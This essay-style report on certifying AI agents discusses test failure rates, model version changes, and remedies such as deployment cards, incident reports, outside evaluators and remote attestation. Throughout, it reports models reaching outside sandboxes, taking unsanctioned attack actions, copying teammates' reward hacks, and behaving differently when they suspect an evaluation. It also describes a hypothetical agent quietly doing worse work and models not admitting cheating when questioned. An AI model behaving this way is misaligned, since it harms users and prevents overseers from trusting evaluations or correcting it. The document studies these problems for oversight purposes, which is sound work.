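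An agent can pass a test and still make many mistakes in use. If it gets just under 1 refund in 1,000 wrong and handles a million a year, it will make nearly a thousand mistakes a year. If a fraudster's attempts to trigger such a mistake each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of working, the fraudster has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 3,000 attempts.

### A new version may behave differently

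All those runs used one version of the agent. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox. Mythos 5, released in June, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2, released in November.

A website that banned agents running on Mythos 5 because of the first figure would have had little reason to ban them after the upgrade. But the rate could have worsened just as quickly, between two of AIUC-1's quarterly tests.

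Whether a new model oversteps its authorization more or less often than an older one can depend on the test. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

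Both results can be correct because they came from different tests. AISI had another AI system simulate the whole exercise, turned off Astra's security filters, and looked at a range of attack activities, including attacks on software that other people depend on. A certificate with only the words "stays within scope" would hide the disagreement, so it should include the test as well as the version.

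Test results also depend on what counts as failure. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that leaves something useful just outside a weak sandbox. Recent Claude models went outside the sandbox for it in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models. A certifier who counted every step outside the sandbox would therefore give these models a much worse score than one who counted only the misbehavior that followed.

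Repeating 3,000 runs after every update would be expensive. A shorter retest can still catch a large deterioration, though passing it doesn't re-establish the original claim. If an update raises the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, a test of 300 runs has a 95 percent chance of showing at least one failure. An agent whose failure rate hadn't changed would also fail at least once in about a quarter of such tests, so a failure should lead to more testing before anyone withdraws the certificate.

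### The same agent in another setting

An agent's behavior can vary even when its version stays the same. For example, a certifier might test a coding agent on accounting software, and a customer might then use the agent to write attack tools for an authorized security test. The agent could put less effort into that work without telling anyone.

If the agent openly refused the job, the customer could at least look for another tool. If it quietly did worse work, the customer would keep relying on test results that didn't apply to the job.

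An agent may also behave differently when it works with other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, most cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and the share rose to 94 percent when the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted. Most agents copied cheats even when they were labeled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

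The experiments used tasks with automated checks, so the percentages may not apply to shopping or refunds. The results still undermine a certificate based on solo tests when the agent will work in a team.

Instructions can change the results too. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, could cut how often Claude reached outside the sandbox by more than 90% in the best case. Operators may therefore benefit from writing careful instructions, but a result that a certifier obtains with one operator's instructions may not hold for another's.

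Testing every setting separately soon becomes impractical. A refund agent that works in five languages and on three kinds of product, either alone or in a team, has 30 settings. Supporting the 1 in 1,000 claim in every setting would take about 90,000 clean runs in total.

### When an agent suspects a test

More test runs don't help if the agent behaves differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. In 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, as 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

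A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without concluding that it is, or acting on it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites evidence more closely tied to behavior. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during audits and judged that test awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

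One small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behavior. peralice placed Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat, then added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent. For Fable 5.1, it barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. peralice spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative, and the published comparison covers only one environment.

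In the worst case for a certifier, an agent would recognize 96 percent of its test runs as tests and always behave well in those. Only 120 of 3,000 runs without a failure would then be informative, and the certifier could conclude only that the failure rate is below about 2.5 percent, instead of below 0.1 percent. AISI's figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, but the certifier would have to rule it out.

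Awareness of being tested can also make behavior worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the AISI incident in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They therefore advise evaluators to count bad behavior as evidence of a problem even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

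Certifiers can count a failed test against an agent, but a clean result may reflect either good behavior or the agent recognizing the test. The same doubt affects comparisons between versions. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the evaluation. Transformer, an AI news publication, reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found its own tests of GPT-6 Astra less useful because of test recognition.

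### Records of behavior in use

Several kinds of evidence could supplement tests, and each helps with different difficulties:

| Remedy | Helps with | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Records of behavior in use | Rare failures, settings, evaluation awareness | New versions, failures nobody detects |
| Incident reports | Rare failures, settings no tester thought of | How often failures happen |
| Outside evaluators with inside access | New versions, evaluation awareness | Agents that customers build |
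| Remote attestation | Undisclosed changes of version | How any version behaves |

Hadfield and colleagues propose regular data on models in use. These data could take the form of a model deployment card, which would complement the system card by reporting how a model behaved after release.

For refund agents, a useful card would give the number of refunds and errors, broken down by version and setting. The volume would make rare failures visible. An agent that handles 10,000 refunds a day gets through 3,000 in a little over seven hours. Because these refunds are for real customers, the agent also has less reason to suspect a test. A new version would start with no record, but an operator could give it a small share of the work first.

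Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached real systems during security evaluations, and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which an initial scan flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

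A count of errors means little without an estimate of how many the search misses. If the search finds only half of them, the true error rate is twice the published rate. A company could estimate this by planting known failures in the records and counting how many the search catches. An outsider should check that work, because a company could make its own card look better than it should, just as an agent's owner can buy fake ratings.

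### Incident reports

Anyone affected by an agent can report an incident, even without access to its logs, so reports can reveal failures that no tester or company looked for. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. Its software labels the reports using a language model and rates 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm.

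Nobody has verified these reports, and they can't be used to calculate a failure rate without a count of tasks. They are more useful as a reason to investigate than as a score. A certifier could require operators to report serious incidents within a few days, and could review the certificate after each report.

Victims also have to notice that something went wrong, and an agent's own account may not help. Axios reports that models that had cheated on AISI's security evaluations often failed to admit it when AISI questioned them. Logs are more reliable so far. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 25 cases with elements of both overreach and deception, and five in which the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in these cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all.

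### Outside evaluators with inside access

Companies hold most of those logs, and until recently outsiders saw little of them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the terms on which the evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's August assessment. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions, but readers had to trust that Anthropic would have allowed a harsher review.

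Anthropic changed these terms in October. It gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and dropped its veto over their reports, though it can still require narrow redactions.

Evaluators in this position can compare a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in daily use, the most direct way to find out whether evaluation awareness matters. They can also examine a new version before customers get it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes with scale, underestimated evaluation awareness and hidden dependence on context as limits of its assessment, so outsiders know where to look first. Preparing for outside evaluators can also help a developer find its own mistakes, as when Anthropic discovered the transcripts its first scan had missed while assembling material for METR.

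But six people can't read 481 million transcripts, so they depend partly on search software, which may be the company's own. They also study the developer's models rather than the agents that customers build with them, so a clinic that builds a booking agent would still have to test it.

### Proof that the tested system is the one running

Remote attestation addresses the risk that an operator gets one system certified and runs another. Suppose a shop wants to check a purchasing agent:

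1. As the agent's software and model load, protected hardware in the server computes a hash of them.
2. The shop sends the server a random number.
3. The hardware signs the hash and the random number with a key that the chip's maker vouches for.
4. The shop compares the hash with the one in the certificate. The random number proves that the answer is new and not a recording.

If the operator has switched to a cheaper model, the hashes differ. The check would also expose an upgraded copy that presents the original agent's credential. The check requires only the hash, so the operator doesn't have to reveal the model.

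A matching hash shows that the test results belong to this system, but it doesn't fix any weaknesses in those results. If 3,000 test runs missed a flaw, the system still has it. The hash can cover the operator's fixed instructions, but not the messages the agent receives from other agents, which in Vaid's experiments were enough to change how most agents behaved.

The operator also can't use its own hardware to attest to a model that runs on an AI company's servers. The AI company would have to attest to the model and keep each certified version available until its certificates expire.
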